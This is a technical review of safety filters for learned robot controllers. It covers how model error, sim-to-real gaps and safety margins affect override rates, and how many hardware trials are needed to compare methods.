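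Overrides can also start this process. Vamsi and colleagues prepared for this when they trained a network to imitate a planner on an empty track. They disturbed a fixed share of the planner's commands so that the training data also included states off its usual path. The network still had trouble with obstacles, which it had never encountered in training. At 4 m/s with the filter on, the car got stuck in 44 of 200 runs using this network and in 31 using the planner, which took obstacles into account.

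### How model error breaks the backup plan

The plan check of Hose and colleagues depends on the prediction model in a further way, because the backup is the remainder of an old plan. If the machine starts in state x₀ and carries out the plan's first command u₀, the remainder is certain to respect the constraints only if the machine arrives exactly where the model f predicted, at

x₁ = f(x₀, u₀).

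Clement and colleagues state the same condition in their proof. On hardware, the machine reaches x₁ + e instead of x₁, where e contains the model error and the effects of noise and delay.

This error can grow along the plan. If the model enlarges the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step, the predicted path can be off by

Lᵏ ‖e‖

after k more steps. With L = 1.2 and an error of 1 cm, the difference after nine steps can be as much as 5.2 cm. A backup that originally passed a wall with 3 cm to spare may now hit it. The plan may also miss the terminal set.

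The network's new plan can fail at the same moment, leaving the filter with no safe plan. The induction proof excludes this case, so Hose and colleagues' algorithm does not test the backup again. If the network's plan fails, the filter applies the backup and logs an ordinary override. If the network's plan passes but a backup that now leads into the wall has a lower cost, the filter would reject the safe plan and apply the unsafe one.

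If both plans fail, Clement and colleagues' program runs the full solver once and records a failure if that finds no plan either. In their exact simulations, no filtered run needed the solver. On a real arm, the solver could find a plan too late. It took 35 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 270 ms, while a normal filter decision took about 0.4 ms.

Other filters that check plans have the same weakness. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes two common kinds, predictive safety filters and model predictive shielding. Both accept a command when a safe continuation exists from the state the model predicts, but the machine may reach a different state.

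### Why acceptance can rise or fall

Hardware tests often differ from simulated ones in ways that make the task easier. Engineers may drive an expensive robot more slowly or start it further from obstacles. Suppose the real car approaches the wall at 1 m/s instead of 2 m/s, with the same weak brakes, delay and sensor error. The distance needed falls to

0.05 + 0.1 + 1²/(2 × 3.2) + 0.03 = 0.336 m.

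A filter that accounts for all these differences accepts 54 decisions, then brakes for the next nine until the car stops. Its acceptance rate is 86%, higher than the 71% in simulation, even though every part of the car is worse than its simulated version.

Vamsi and colleagues measured how speed affects the share of states from which a crash is unavoidable. They sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle and simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each. Outside the obstacle, every manoeuvre ended in a collision from 0.34% of the states below 1 m/s and 4.37% of the states above 4 m/s. In a slow test, the filter therefore has to intervene in fewer states, and the acceptance rate is a poor predictor of the rate at full speed.

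Model error can raise acceptance even at the same speed if the filter compares the costs of the old and new plans, as the filters of Hose and Clement do. In an exact simulation, it is hard for the network to improve on the old plan's cost because the machine is exactly where that plan predicted. On hardware, the machine is in a state the old plan was not made for, while the network plans from the latest measurement, so its plan may pass the cost comparison more often. This effect should be strongest when almost all rejections come from cost, as in the simulated reactor, but neither group has tested it on a physical machine.

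Other differences lower acceptance, including noise near a limit, missed deadlines that trigger the backup, and narrower spaces like the laboratory racetrack. Several differences can act at once and offset each other, so similar rates in simulation and on hardware don't prove that the simulator is accurate. For example, a slower test could raise acceptance by ten percentage points while noise lowers it by ten.

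Engineers can use a detailed log to separate some of these causes. They can rerun the filter on the recorded measurements and proposals without a time limit. If a decision changes, the original had a timing problem. They can also compare each measured state with the state the model predicted one step earlier. This shows how well the model fits, even if the filter accepted every command, but it cannot separate model error from sensor error.

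### When a guarantee carries over to the machine

A proof about a model applies to a physical machine only if the machine does what the model allows. Gurriet makes this precise with models that predict a set of possible motions instead of a single one. Let x be the machine's true state, u the command that actually takes effect, and F(x, u) the set of rates of change that the model allows. The model is *valid* in a region if

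dx/dt ∈ F(x, u)

for every state and command in that region. For the Segway, F contains the motion for every mass from 70 to 75 kg, so the model was valid for the empty vehicle and invalid with the weight on board.

Gurriet's guarantee also requires limits on three quantities: the difference between the estimated and true state, the difference between the requested and actual command, and the time between measurement and action. Engineers can check all these conditions only by measurement, which can increase their confidence in a model but never prove that it will stay valid. A larger set F is more likely to be valid but makes the filter more cautious.

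Several groups estimate from data how large the set must be. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) computes a *simulation-gap function* γ(x, u), which bounds how far the simple model's prediction can be from the next state in a more detailed simulator. The bound depends on the state and the command, so it can be small for a robot moving slowly and large for one turning fast. A filter that used this bound could be cautious only where the model is poor. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represents γ with a neural network and gives a guarantee that also covers states outside the training data.

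*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random noise. With a chosen probability, the average next state lies within γ of the model's prediction. Individual next states can still fall outside this range, so a filter would have to allow for the noise separately.

These three studies compare a simple model with a detailed simulator, so their limits apply to a physical machine only as far as the simulator matches it. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) instead defines the gap as the difference between a model and the true system. Its example models a four-legged robot as a unicycle, a point that moves forwards and turns. The method sends the model and the robot the same command and compares their positions and headings a tenth of a second later, so the measured gap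 includes the effects of legs, delays and slipping feet.

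## What tests in simulation and on hardware have found

Few studies report how often the same filter overrides its controller both in simulation and on hardware. Musau and colleagues did so for their racing car, where acceptance of the camera network's commands fell from 94% in simulation to 12% on the physical car. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) reports both rates for a walking robot. Other studies compare the two settings by the size of the overrides, the number of violations or, most often, the share of runs without a collision.

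### Override rates on a humanoid robot

Li used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg. A hand-written controller steers it towards a target by choosing a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a separate walking controller converts these into joint movements. A learned filter estimates from sensor data how safe the proposed speeds are, and if the estimate falls below a threshold, a learned backup chooses the speeds instead. Li compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both, each with and without a *world model*, a network that predicts what the sensors will register after the next command.

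Li trained the filters in simulation and tested them on the robot in ten arrangements of start, goal and obstacle, the same ten for every filter. Li then recorded 157 walks under remote control, continued the filters' training on these recordings and tested again. The override rates are averages over runs:

| Filter | Overrides: simulation | Overrides: robot | Overrides: robot, after extra training | Collisions: simulation | Collisions: robot | Collisions: robot, after extra training |
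|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 37.3% | 45.3% | 39.1% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Camera | 23.2% | 48.7% | 42.5% | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 28.9% | 38.2% | 31.5% | 18% | 20% | 10% |
| Laser, world model | 44.6% | 47.2% | 41.0% | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| Camera, world model | 18.5% | 46.8% | 40.0% | 27% | 80% | 40% |
| Both, world model | 32.2% | 39.7% | 33.0% | 19% | 20% | 10% |

Before the extra training, all six override rates were higher on the robot than in simulation. A worse controller is unlikely to explain this, because the controller that proposed the speeds followed the same formula in both settings. The test scenes are a more likely explanation. In simulation, one run in ten had no obstacle, and the unfiltered robot collided in 49% of runs. On hardware, an obstacle always stood close to the straight path, and the unfiltered robot hit it in all ten runs. A filter should override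 more often in the hardware test even if the simulator is perfect. The walking controllers also differed, and the real robot moved at about half the simulated speed.

The extra training allows a cleaner comparison because it changed only the filters, not the robot, the controller or the scenes. Override rates fell by six to seven percentage points for every filter, and collisions fell too. This is consistent with the override rate measuring the filter.

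The camera filter's results show that safety is hard to infer from the override rate. In simulation, it overrode less often than the laser and combined filters, and its robot collided most. On hardware, before the extra training, it had the highest override rate in the table, yet its robot still collided in eight out of ten runs. The filter may have intervened too late, at the wrong moments or with the wrong speeds, but the override rate does not show which.

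Many of the overrides probably happened when the robot was already within 1 m of an obstacle, rather than as early precautions. The filters learned to treat any distance below 1 m as a failure, yet the robot's closest approach averaged less than 1 m with every filter, in both simulation and hardware tests. An accurate filter keeps overriding for as long as the robot is that close.

### Override size and violations

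Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, measured override size in both settings. Their robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, and a network trained by reinforcement learning made it walk. A barrier filter corrected the motor torques 400 times a second to respect limits on joint position, speed and torque and to prevent the robot's limbs from colliding. One version of the filter made the smallest possible change to the torques. The other made the smallest possible change to the joint accelerations that the torques should produce. Each mode ran for about a minute in simulation and about a minute on the robot:

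| | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean override size, torque version | 2.1 Nm | 2.6 Nm |
| Mean override size, acceleration version | 7.4 Nm | 12.4 Nm |
| Violations per second without a filter | 3.14 | 10.04 |
| Violations per second, torque version | 0 | 0.80 |
| Violations per second, acceleration version | 0 | 1.32 |

Override size grew by about a quarter with the torque version and by two-thirds with the acceleration version. The acceleration version relies more on the model of the robot's mass, which was inaccurate. The manufacturer's file was off by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight, and Muraccioli and colleagues could correct it only approximately.

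Torque limits account for 97% of the drop from 10.04 to 0.80 violations per second. The network alone exceeded these limits 8.97 times per second, and with either filter it never did. A program that clipped each torque at its limit would probably have achieved much of this reduction, but Muraccioli and colleagues tested clipping only in simulation. Violations of the speed limits changed little. There were 1.05 per second without a filter, 0.80 with the torque version and 1.32 with the acceleration version.

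Their analysis explains why speed violations can survive on hardware. Let h be the speed limit minus a joint's speed. The filter chooses an acceleration for which dh/dt ≥ −λh, where λ is a positive constant. If the real acceleration differs from the chosen one by at most δ, the joint satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −λh − δ,

and solving this inequality gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

A joint that starts within its limit can therefore exceed it by at most δ/λ. With δ = 5 rad/s² and λ = 50 per second, the excess is at most 0.1 rad/s. In simulation δ is close to zero, and so is the excess. An excess of 0.001 rad/s and one of 0.1 rad/s each count as one violation, so a violation count should come with the size of the largest excess.

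### When studies report only outcomes

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, tested a filter for four-legged robots that adapts to the floor. It compares where the robot should be after two seconds of commands with where it actually is. The larger the difference, the larger the disturbance the filter assumes, and the earlier it intervenes. The robot was a Unitree Go1, and three of its controllers appear in both the simulated and the physical tests. One is a network that walks and avoids obstacles by itself. The other two combine a learned walking controller with either a planner or a simple rule that heads straight for the goal. The numbers of collisions were:

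| Controller | Simulation, 100 runs: no filter | Simulation: filter | Normal floor, 10 runs: no filter | Normal floor: filter | Slippery floor, 10 runs: no filter | Slippery floor: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Planner | 28 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Straight to goal | 80 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In simulation, the robot crossed an area with four randomly placed round obstacles while carrying a changed load on a floor with changed friction. The physical robot went through a maze of walls and round obstacles, with an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle in the slippery tests. With two further controllers tested only on hardware, the filter reduced collisions from 31 to 1 in 50 runs on the normal floor, and from 48 to 9 on the slippery one. Compared with simulation, the unfiltered network did better on the normal floor and far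 worse on the tarpaulin, so describing a test only as "on hardware" omits conditions that affect the result.

Lin and colleagues report override rates only for successful runs in simulation, and these rates were a poor measure of safety. When they switched off the disturbance estimate, the override rate was 61% or 62% for all three controllers, while the collision rate ranged from 22% to 79%. A competing filter for the single network overrode 3% of steps and allowed 20 collisions in 100 runs, while their own filter overrode 59% of steps and allowed 9. They also warn that delays and position errors on a real robot can look like disturbances and make the filter more cautious. This should raise the override rate on hardware, but it can't be checked without hardware rates.

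Outcomes can also rank methods differently in the two settings. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, had a seven-jointed Flexiv arm carry a heavy load around an obstacle. They compared plain model predictive control, the same controller with a safety filter behind it, and their own method, which requires each plan to end in a learned safe set. The shares of runs without a collision, with plans of twelve steps, were:

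| | Simulation, 100 runs | Arm, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain predictive control | 83% | 30% |
| With a safety filter | 90% | 40% |
| Safe set built into the plan | 84% | 80% |

The safety filter ranked first in simulation but a distant second on the arm, where the test conditions were different. For safety, Wang and colleagues set stricter limits on joint speed and penalised fast movements. The task lasted 5 s instead of 15 s, each plan covered 0.6 s instead of 0.48 s, and the load weighed 7.5 kg, although the safe set was based on 6.8 kg. The obstacle existed only in software, so a failed run did no damage.

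Slower movement can weaken the filter because the arm needs more time to move out of the way. If the safe set was learned for faster joints, it would include states from which the slower arm could no longer avoid the obstacle. Wang and colleagues do not explain the filter's drop. Testing the simulated arm under the hardware limits would show how much of the drop those limits caused.

*ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) reports a better result on hardware than such drops would suggest. Its ground robot drives at a constant 1 m/s, so the filter can only steer. A network trained entirely on synthetic data turns a local map into a barrier function h, which the filter uses to correct a conventional planner's steering 200 times a second. In 100 simulated runs, the filtered planner beat three planners without this filter. On the real robot it succeeded in all ten runs, while the others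 succeeded in two, four and seven. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) extends the approach to moving obstacles and reports better collision avoidance than hand-designed methods.

In one of the physical runs, h dipped slightly below zero several times, meaning the robot had left the filter's safe set. It hit nothing, which Derajić and colleagues attribute to a small buffer zone around the obstacles. This run would be unsafe if violations were defined as negative values of h, but safe if they were defined as collisions. When simulation and hardware tests use different definitions, their reported safety may differ only because violations were counted differently.

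### How much of the system was physical

A hardware test can run the filter only in simulation. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), a drone imitated a spacecraft that flies around another to inspect it. The drone flew a scaled-down copy of the spacecraft's path, with one metre in space reduced to about 1.5 cm in the laboratory.

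In six experiments, the controller worked from the simulated state, as did the filter in those that used one, and the drone only followed the resulting path. The filter therefore made the same decisions as in the simulation, and the drone's flight could not affect the override rate. In one of these experiments, a conventional controller steered straight for the other spacecraft. The filter stopped the simulated craft at the required distance of 10 m, but the drone, whose position the filter did not receive, came slightly closer than that.

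Dunlap and colleagues then repeated three experiments using the drone's measured position and speed as the input. With the same collision-seeking controller, both the simulated craft and the drone now crossed the 10 m boundary before settling around it. The barrier condition pushed them back after they crossed, as it should when h is negative. In the two experiments with a network, noisy measurements changed the path enough to bring the drone close to the laboratory wall, where a separate filter that protects the drone took over. A log of this system would need to record which filter acted, since the second one does not enforce the spacecraft's constraints. Dunlap and colleagues describe the spacecraft filter's overrides as frequent in one experiment but do not count them.

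The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Machine | Tests in simulation | Tests on hardware | Override rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Humanoid | Number not stated | 10 per filter, before and after extra training | In both settings |
| Muraccioli and colleagues | Humanoid | About 1 minute per mode | About 1 minute per mode | No, but override size in both |
| Lin and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 100 per method | 10 per method and floor | In simulation only |
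| Wang and colleagues | Robot arm | 100 per method | 10 trials | No |
| Derajić and colleagues | Ground robot | 100 runs | 10 per method | No |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Drone as spacecraft | None separate from the flights | 6 with simulated inputs, 3 with measured ones | No |

### Estimating the gap formally

Engineers can avoid many hardware trials if they first measure how far the machine deviates from its model. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* does this by adding the measured gap to the model as a random disturbance. At each step of a simulated run, the disturbance takes a random value from a set D. The method gives every run a score s, which is higher for safer behaviour, and records the lowest score s* among N runs. It then guarantees, with confidence at least

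1 − (1 − ε)^N,

that a new random run scores at least s* with probability at least 1 − ε.

If more than a share ε of all possible runs would score below s*, the lowest score in the sample, then none of the N sampled runs fell into the worst share ε. Each run avoids that share with probability 1 − ε, so all N avoid it with probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, 299 runs are enough. If the lowest score among them counts as safe, at least 99% of new runs should be safe too. The same reasoning applies to other scores, such as a run's acceptance rate. At least 99% of new runs should reach the lowest acceptance rate among the 299.

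The guarantee applies to the simulated machine with its added disturbance, and it assumes that the sampled runs are independent and come from the same distribution as new runs. It extends to hardware only if the disturbance represents the real errors well. According to the paper, hardware should behave similarly, and all of its physical demonstrations on two systems succeeded.

Errors on real hardware may persist from step to step instead of varying randomly. Suppose a robot's position error at each step lies between −1 and 1 cm. If every error is a new random value from this range, the total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If a badly calibrated wheel adds 1 cm in the same direction at every step, the total is a metre. The errors stay within D at every step in both cases, but simulations with random disturbances would almost never produce the steady drift caused by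 the wheel.

The measured gap is also a sample, so engineers can apply the same formula to it and take the largest of N independently measured deviations as the bound. But if a bound holds for 99% of single steps and the exceptions occur independently, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one exception. For 95% of such runs to contain none, the probability of an exception at each step, ε, can be at most about 0.0005, which requires roughly 6,000 independent measurements.

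### How many hardware trials a comparison needs

These studies commonly run ten physical trials per method, which leaves wide uncertainty. If the trials are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, which Clement and colleagues applied to simulated episodes, gives a 95% interval of about 43 percentage points on either side of the measured rate. A measured safety rate of 80% could therefore reflect a true rate as low as 37%, and a measured rate of 40% could reflect a true rate as high as 83%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes 738 trials.

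For simple successes and failures, exact binomial intervals are narrower. Wang and colleagues' own method succeeded in eight of ten trials, which gives an interval of 44% to 97%, and the safety filter succeeded in four of ten, which gives 12% to 74%. If both were equally safe, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 17% for a difference at least this extreme, so ten trials of each do not establish which is better on the arm. They do show that the filter did worse than in simulation, where it succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, because a drop that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

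A perfect record in ten runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain. A robot that succeeds in 74% of runs on average has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 100% success rate that Derajić and colleagues report is compatible with one failure in four. Showing a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence would take 59 successes in a row.

To compare two methods with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual normal approximation gives the number of trials per method as

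n ≈ ( 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. With this many trials, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| True success rates | Trials per method |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |

As with the simulated episodes, control steps cannot be treated as independent samples in place of runs. Successive decisions start from almost the same state, so if the filter overrides one, it will probably override the next. In Li's results for the laser filter before the extra training, the override rate averaged 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.8 percentage points between runs. If each run consisted of 100 independent decisions, the standard deviation would be only 5 points. The observed value corresponds to about 3.5 independent decisions per run (0.453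 × 0.547 / 0.268²), so the ten runs together give as much information about the average as 35 independent decisions.

The 95% interval for this average, calculated from the ten runs, extends about 19 percentage points either side. It includes the simulated rate of 37.3%, so the rise on hardware could be due to chance. The simulated rate lies outside the corresponding interval only for the two camera filters. The drops of six to seven points after the extra training are also small compared with the spread between runs, although the rate fell in all six cases.

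Researchers can compare methods more precisely with the same number of trials by starting every method from the same states, which removes the variation caused by some arrangements being hard for any method. This paired comparison uses only the pairs in which one method succeeds and the other fails. In Li's tests the unfiltered robot failed in all ten arrangements, so each of the eight successes with the retrained combined filter is a pair in the filter's favour. If the filter made no difference, the probability that all eight pairs would favour the same method would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

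The retrained camera filter succeeded in four of the same ten arrangements and the combined filter in eight, but ten arrangements are too few to establish that the filters differ. Even if the combined filter succeeded wherever the camera filter did, only four pairs of runs would differ, and if the filters were equally good, all four would favor the same one 12.5% of the time. About 80 pairs could replace the 199 trials per method needed to distinguish success rates of 80% and 90%, provided the better method succeeds wherever the other does. Pairing brings no gain if the outcomes of the two runs in a pair are independent.

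Muraccioli and colleagues used 200 paired starts, but only in simulation, because such tests could damage a physical robot. With a fast walking command, the filter that changed torques least raised the median time before a fall or violation from about 2.6 s to 3.1 s. Pairing made even this half-second difference statistically clear. On uneven ground, where the robot typically lasted 10 to 11 s, the paired differences were small enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 s. In physical tests, Li's approach of fixing the arrangements in advance is a practical substitute for paired starts, but the results for each arrangement have to be published because averages don't show which runs differed.

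## How safety margins affect acceptance and task performance

Engineers make the machine keep an extra distance from each constraint, called a *margin*, to cover errors in the prediction model, the measurements and the timing. The margin's effect on the acceptance rate depends on where engineers put it. A margin in the filter shrinks the set of commands that the filter accepts, whereas a margin in the network's training examples keeps the network's proposals farther from the constraints, so an unchanged filter accepts more of them.

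### Margins in the filter and in the teacher

A network trained by imitation copies a *teacher*, usually a solver that computes good plans. Suppose a car must stop before a line, and the network copies the teacher's stopping point with an error of up to 4 cm in either direction, spread evenly. The filter accepts a plan if it ends far enough before the line:

| Teacher stops | Filter requires | Network's plans end | Plans accepted |
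|---|---|---|---|
| At the line | 0 cm | From 4 cm past the line to 4 cm before it | 50% |
| 5 cm before the line | 0 cm | 1 to 9 cm before the line | 100% |
| 5 cm before the line | 5 cm | 1 to 9 cm before the line | 50% |

The network copies its teacher equally well in every row. With the teacher margin alone, the filter accepts all of the network's plans, but it would also accept a plan that ends exactly at the line, which leaves no room for weak brakes. With both margins, the car has that room, but the acceptance rate returns to 50%.

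Hose and colleagues prove how large the teacher's margin must be for the network's plans to pass the filter's safety tests. From each state x, the teacher plans a list of N commands. Let U(x) be the set of all plans from x that respect the constraints and end in the terminal set. The teacher has a margin ε if U(x) contains every plan whose commands each differ from the teacher's by at most ε. Their Lemma 2 states that if the network copies every command to within ε, its plan is in U(x).

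No entry of P(x) − T(x) exceeds ε in absolute value, so P(x) is one of the plans near the teacher's, all of which are in U(x). The printed proof also places P(x) in the stricter set from which the teacher chooses its own plans. That does not follow, but the result holds without it.

The lemma can also be used to infer command errors from failed plans. On sampled states, only 72% of the quadcopter network's plans passed the safety tests. Hose and colleagues had designed the network's teacher to tolerate command errors of up to 0.005. If the teacher had that margin everywhere, the network must have missed at least one command by more than 0.005 in at least 28% of those states.

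Lemma 2 does not cover the filter's cost comparison. A plan can lie within ε of the teacher's and pass every safety test, but the filter still keeps the backup if the plan costs slightly more. A larger teacher margin would therefore have barely increased acceptance for the chemical reactor, where the cost comparison caused nearly all rejections.

A large enough teacher margin can replace the filter. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) design a teacher that tolerates any command error up to ε, then train a network and prove that its error stays below ε in every relevant state. Their proof relies on how densely the training data cover the states and how fast the commands can change between states. Suppose the network matches the teacher exactly at each training point. If the teacher's command changes by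 at most A per unit of distance and the network's by at most B, the error at a distance r from the nearest training point is at most (A + B)r.

This can require a lot of data. If A + B = 4 and ε = 0.01, every state must lie within 0.0025 of a training point. A grid that fine over four variables, each between 0 and 1, has 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, points. Hose and colleagues can use far less data because their filter catches the unsafe plans in states where the network's error exceeds ε.

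A teacher margin also affects performance, because the network learns to avoid the region near the constraints even where driving through it would be safe and faster. The network gets no examples in states so close to a constraint that the teacher finds no plan with the required margin.

### How prediction errors add up

A single prediction error can grow by a factor of up to L at each later step of a plan, and on a real machine every step can add a new error of up to e. A filter that checks plans therefore needs a larger margin for later steps. If eₖ is the largest possible deviation after k steps, then

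eₖ₊₁ = L eₖ + e, with e₀ = 0.

The old deviation grows by the factor L, and the new step adds another e. Working this out step by step gives e₁ = e, e₂ = e(1 + L), e₃ = e(1 + L + L²), and in general

eₖ = e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

The last form holds for any L other than 1. *Constraint tightening* means that the filter requires the predicted state at step k to stay at least eₖ away from every constraint. For an error of 5 mm per step, the margins are:

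| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 cm | 2.5 cm | 3.1 cm | 6.6 cm |
| 10 | 2.2 cm | 5 cm | 8 cm | 57 cm |
| 20 | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 29 cm | 33 m |

In a corridor 1 m wide, a margin of 8 cm on each side leaves a small robot 84 cm to plan in. A margin of 57 cm leaves no room, so the filter would reject every ten-step plan, however good the network is. Alsmeier and colleagues use the same sum for their teacher and warn that the margin can grow with the length of the plan until, in extreme cases, no plan satisfies the constraints.

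These margins also keep the backup plan safe when the machine does not arrive where the model predicted. After one step, the machine is at most e away from the prediction. If it follows the rest of the old plan, the predicted state at what was step k shifts by at most Lᵏ⁻¹e. The old plan kept a distance of eₖ from the constraint there, so at least

eₖ − Lᵏ⁻¹e = eₖ₋₁

remains. That is exactly the margin the filter now requires, because the state is only k − 1 steps away. The old plan therefore passes the tightened test again. The terminal set needs a margin of its own, so that the command added at the end also remains safe.

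### Feedback in the prediction

The calculation so far assumes that the machine follows the planned commands blindly while the errors grow. A real controller would notice that the machine had drifted and steer it back. A *tube* includes this correction in the prediction. The filter plans a central path z with commands v and assumes that the machine will receive

u = v + K(x − z),

where K determines how strongly the controller reacts to a deviation. The tube is the region around z that contains every state the machine could then reach.

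Suppose a machine follows x′ = 1.5x + u, where x′ is the next state. Each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5 without feedback, but by 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 with a feedback gain of K = −0.7. For an error of 5 mm per step, this feedback reduces the ten-step margin from 57 cm to 2.2 cm. The margin with feedback never exceeds 0.005/(1 − 0.8) = 0.025 m, or 2.5 cm, however long the plan is.

The feedback uses part of the machine's command range, so the plan cannot use all of it. In this example, the correction can be as large as 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.0175, so the planned commands v must stay at least that far from their limits. A stronger K makes the tube narrower but reserves more of the command range for feedback.

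Hose and colleagues use a tube of this kind for their teachers. Its width s grows according to ds/dt = −ρs + w, where w bounds the effect of the errors and ρ is the rate at which feedback removes deviations. If the width starts at zero, it equals (w/ρ)(1 − exp(−ρt)) at time t and levels off at w/ρ.

### Margins in a barrier filter

A barrier filter does not simulate a plan, so its margin goes into the condition on the current command. Suppose the true motion is

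dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d,

where f and g are the model and d is an unknown disturbance of size at most D. The disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ‖∇h(x)‖D, where ∇h is the gradient of the barrier function. The robust condition subtracts this worst case:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h(x)‖D ≥ −α(h(x)).

Any command that satisfies the stricter safety condition keeps the machine in the safe set as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed range D. With this condition, the filter rejects some commands that the ordinary condition would allow, and there may be states in which no permitted command satisfies the stricter condition.

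*Input-to-state safety* is a weaker guarantee that does not require the subtracted term. Muraccioli and colleagues' bound on excess joint speed is an example. If the filter enforces the ordinary condition with α(h) = λh and the disturbance lowers dh/dt by at most δ, a machine that starts in the safe set can leave it, but h never falls below −δ/λ.

Suppose a robot on a moving walkway approaches a line. Both filters limit the robot's own speed, h is the distance to the line, λ is 4 per second, and the walkway can add up to 0.2 m/s. The ordinary filter allows a speed of up to 4h and the robust filter up to 4h − 0.2. If the walkway runs at full speed, the robot can drift up to 5 cm past the line with the ordinary filter but cannot cross it with the robust one. If the walkway stands still, the robot can approach the line itself with the ordinary filter, but the robust one stops it 5 cm short.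 When the learned controller proposes a constant 0.4 m/s, the robust filter intervenes 15 cm from the line and the ordinary one at 10 cm.

### What a margin costs in speed

The braking car shows how a margin slows a machine down. Suppose its sensors see only 1 m ahead, so it must always be able to stop within that distance. It brakes at 4 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 s. With a margin m, its speed v must satisfy

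0.05v + v²/8 ≤ 1 − m,

so its top safe speed is v = −0.2 + √(0.04 + 8(1 − m)).

| Margin | Top safe speed | Time for 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.64 m/s | 38 s |
| 0.08 m | 2.52 m/s | 40 s |
| 0.3 m | 2.17 m/s | 46 s |
| 0.57 m | 1.67 m/s | 60 s |
| 0.9 m | 0.72 m/s | 140 s |

The first few centimetres of safety margin reduce task performance only slightly, but the loss grows faster as the margin approaches the sensor range. A longer decision interval has a similar effect. In SOTER, for example, it moves the switching boundary away from the walls.

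The acceptance rate can change more abruptly than the speed. On an open road, a controller that targets 2.5 m/s never triggers the filter if the margin is 8 cm, but with a margin of 30 cm the filter intervenes every time the car is about to exceed 2.17 m/s. The filter would again accept every command if the controller had learned to drive at 2.1 m/s, which is why some researchers train controllers to avoid triggering their filters.

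### The case for worst-case bounds and the case against

Engineers disagree about how to size a margin. Some want a bound on the worst possible error, because a proof of safety holds only while errors stay within the assumed limits. Gurriet's Segway left its safe set when it carried a weight outside the range he had assumed when computing the set. A margin based on past data would have had the same problem if the data came from the empty vehicle.

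The main objection to a worst-case bound is that it can stop the machine from doing its task. Yu and Fan (2026) object in *LEAP-CBF* particularly to bounds that apply separately at each moment, because the filter must then allow for a disturbance that acts at full strength for ever. Suppose a gust can push the car forwards at 3 m/s², but only for 0.2 s. A filter with a bound of 3 m/s² can count on only 1 m/s² of the car's 4 m/s² braking, so the calculated stopping distance from 2 m/s rises from 0.5 m to 2 m. But the gust can add at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 m/s. Even if all of this came at once, the car would stop from 2.6 m/s in 2.6²/8 = 0.85 m.

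A filter designed by So and colleagues assumes a limit on the disturbance's total effort over time. For each state, they compute the smallest total effort that could cause a failure while a fixed backup controller is in charge. The filter switches to the backup when this effort falls to a chosen budget. In a simple simulated example, they compared it with filters that assume a bound on the disturbance at each moment. Those filters were safer with larger bounds but intervened more. The budget filter was as safe as the safest of them and intervened less. The test favored the budget filter because the disturbances stayed within its budget but exceeded the bounds that the other filters assumed.

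A steady wind, however weak, eventually uses up any fixed disturbance budget, after which the proof no longer applies. The proof also requires the exact value of the smallest effort, which So and colleagues approximate with a neural network.

### Margins fitted to data

Other researchers estimate the margin from measured errors, often by *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, an engineer records 19 prediction errors and uses the largest as the margin. If the next error comes from the same source and the order of the errors carries no information, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance of exceeding the margin.

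This assumption, called *exchangeability*, rarely holds in a control loop because successive errors resemble each other, the wind changes, and the filter itself affects which states the machine visits. The method also needs more data for smaller probabilities. To limit the chance of exceeding the margin to one in a million, the engineer would need 999,999 recorded errors.

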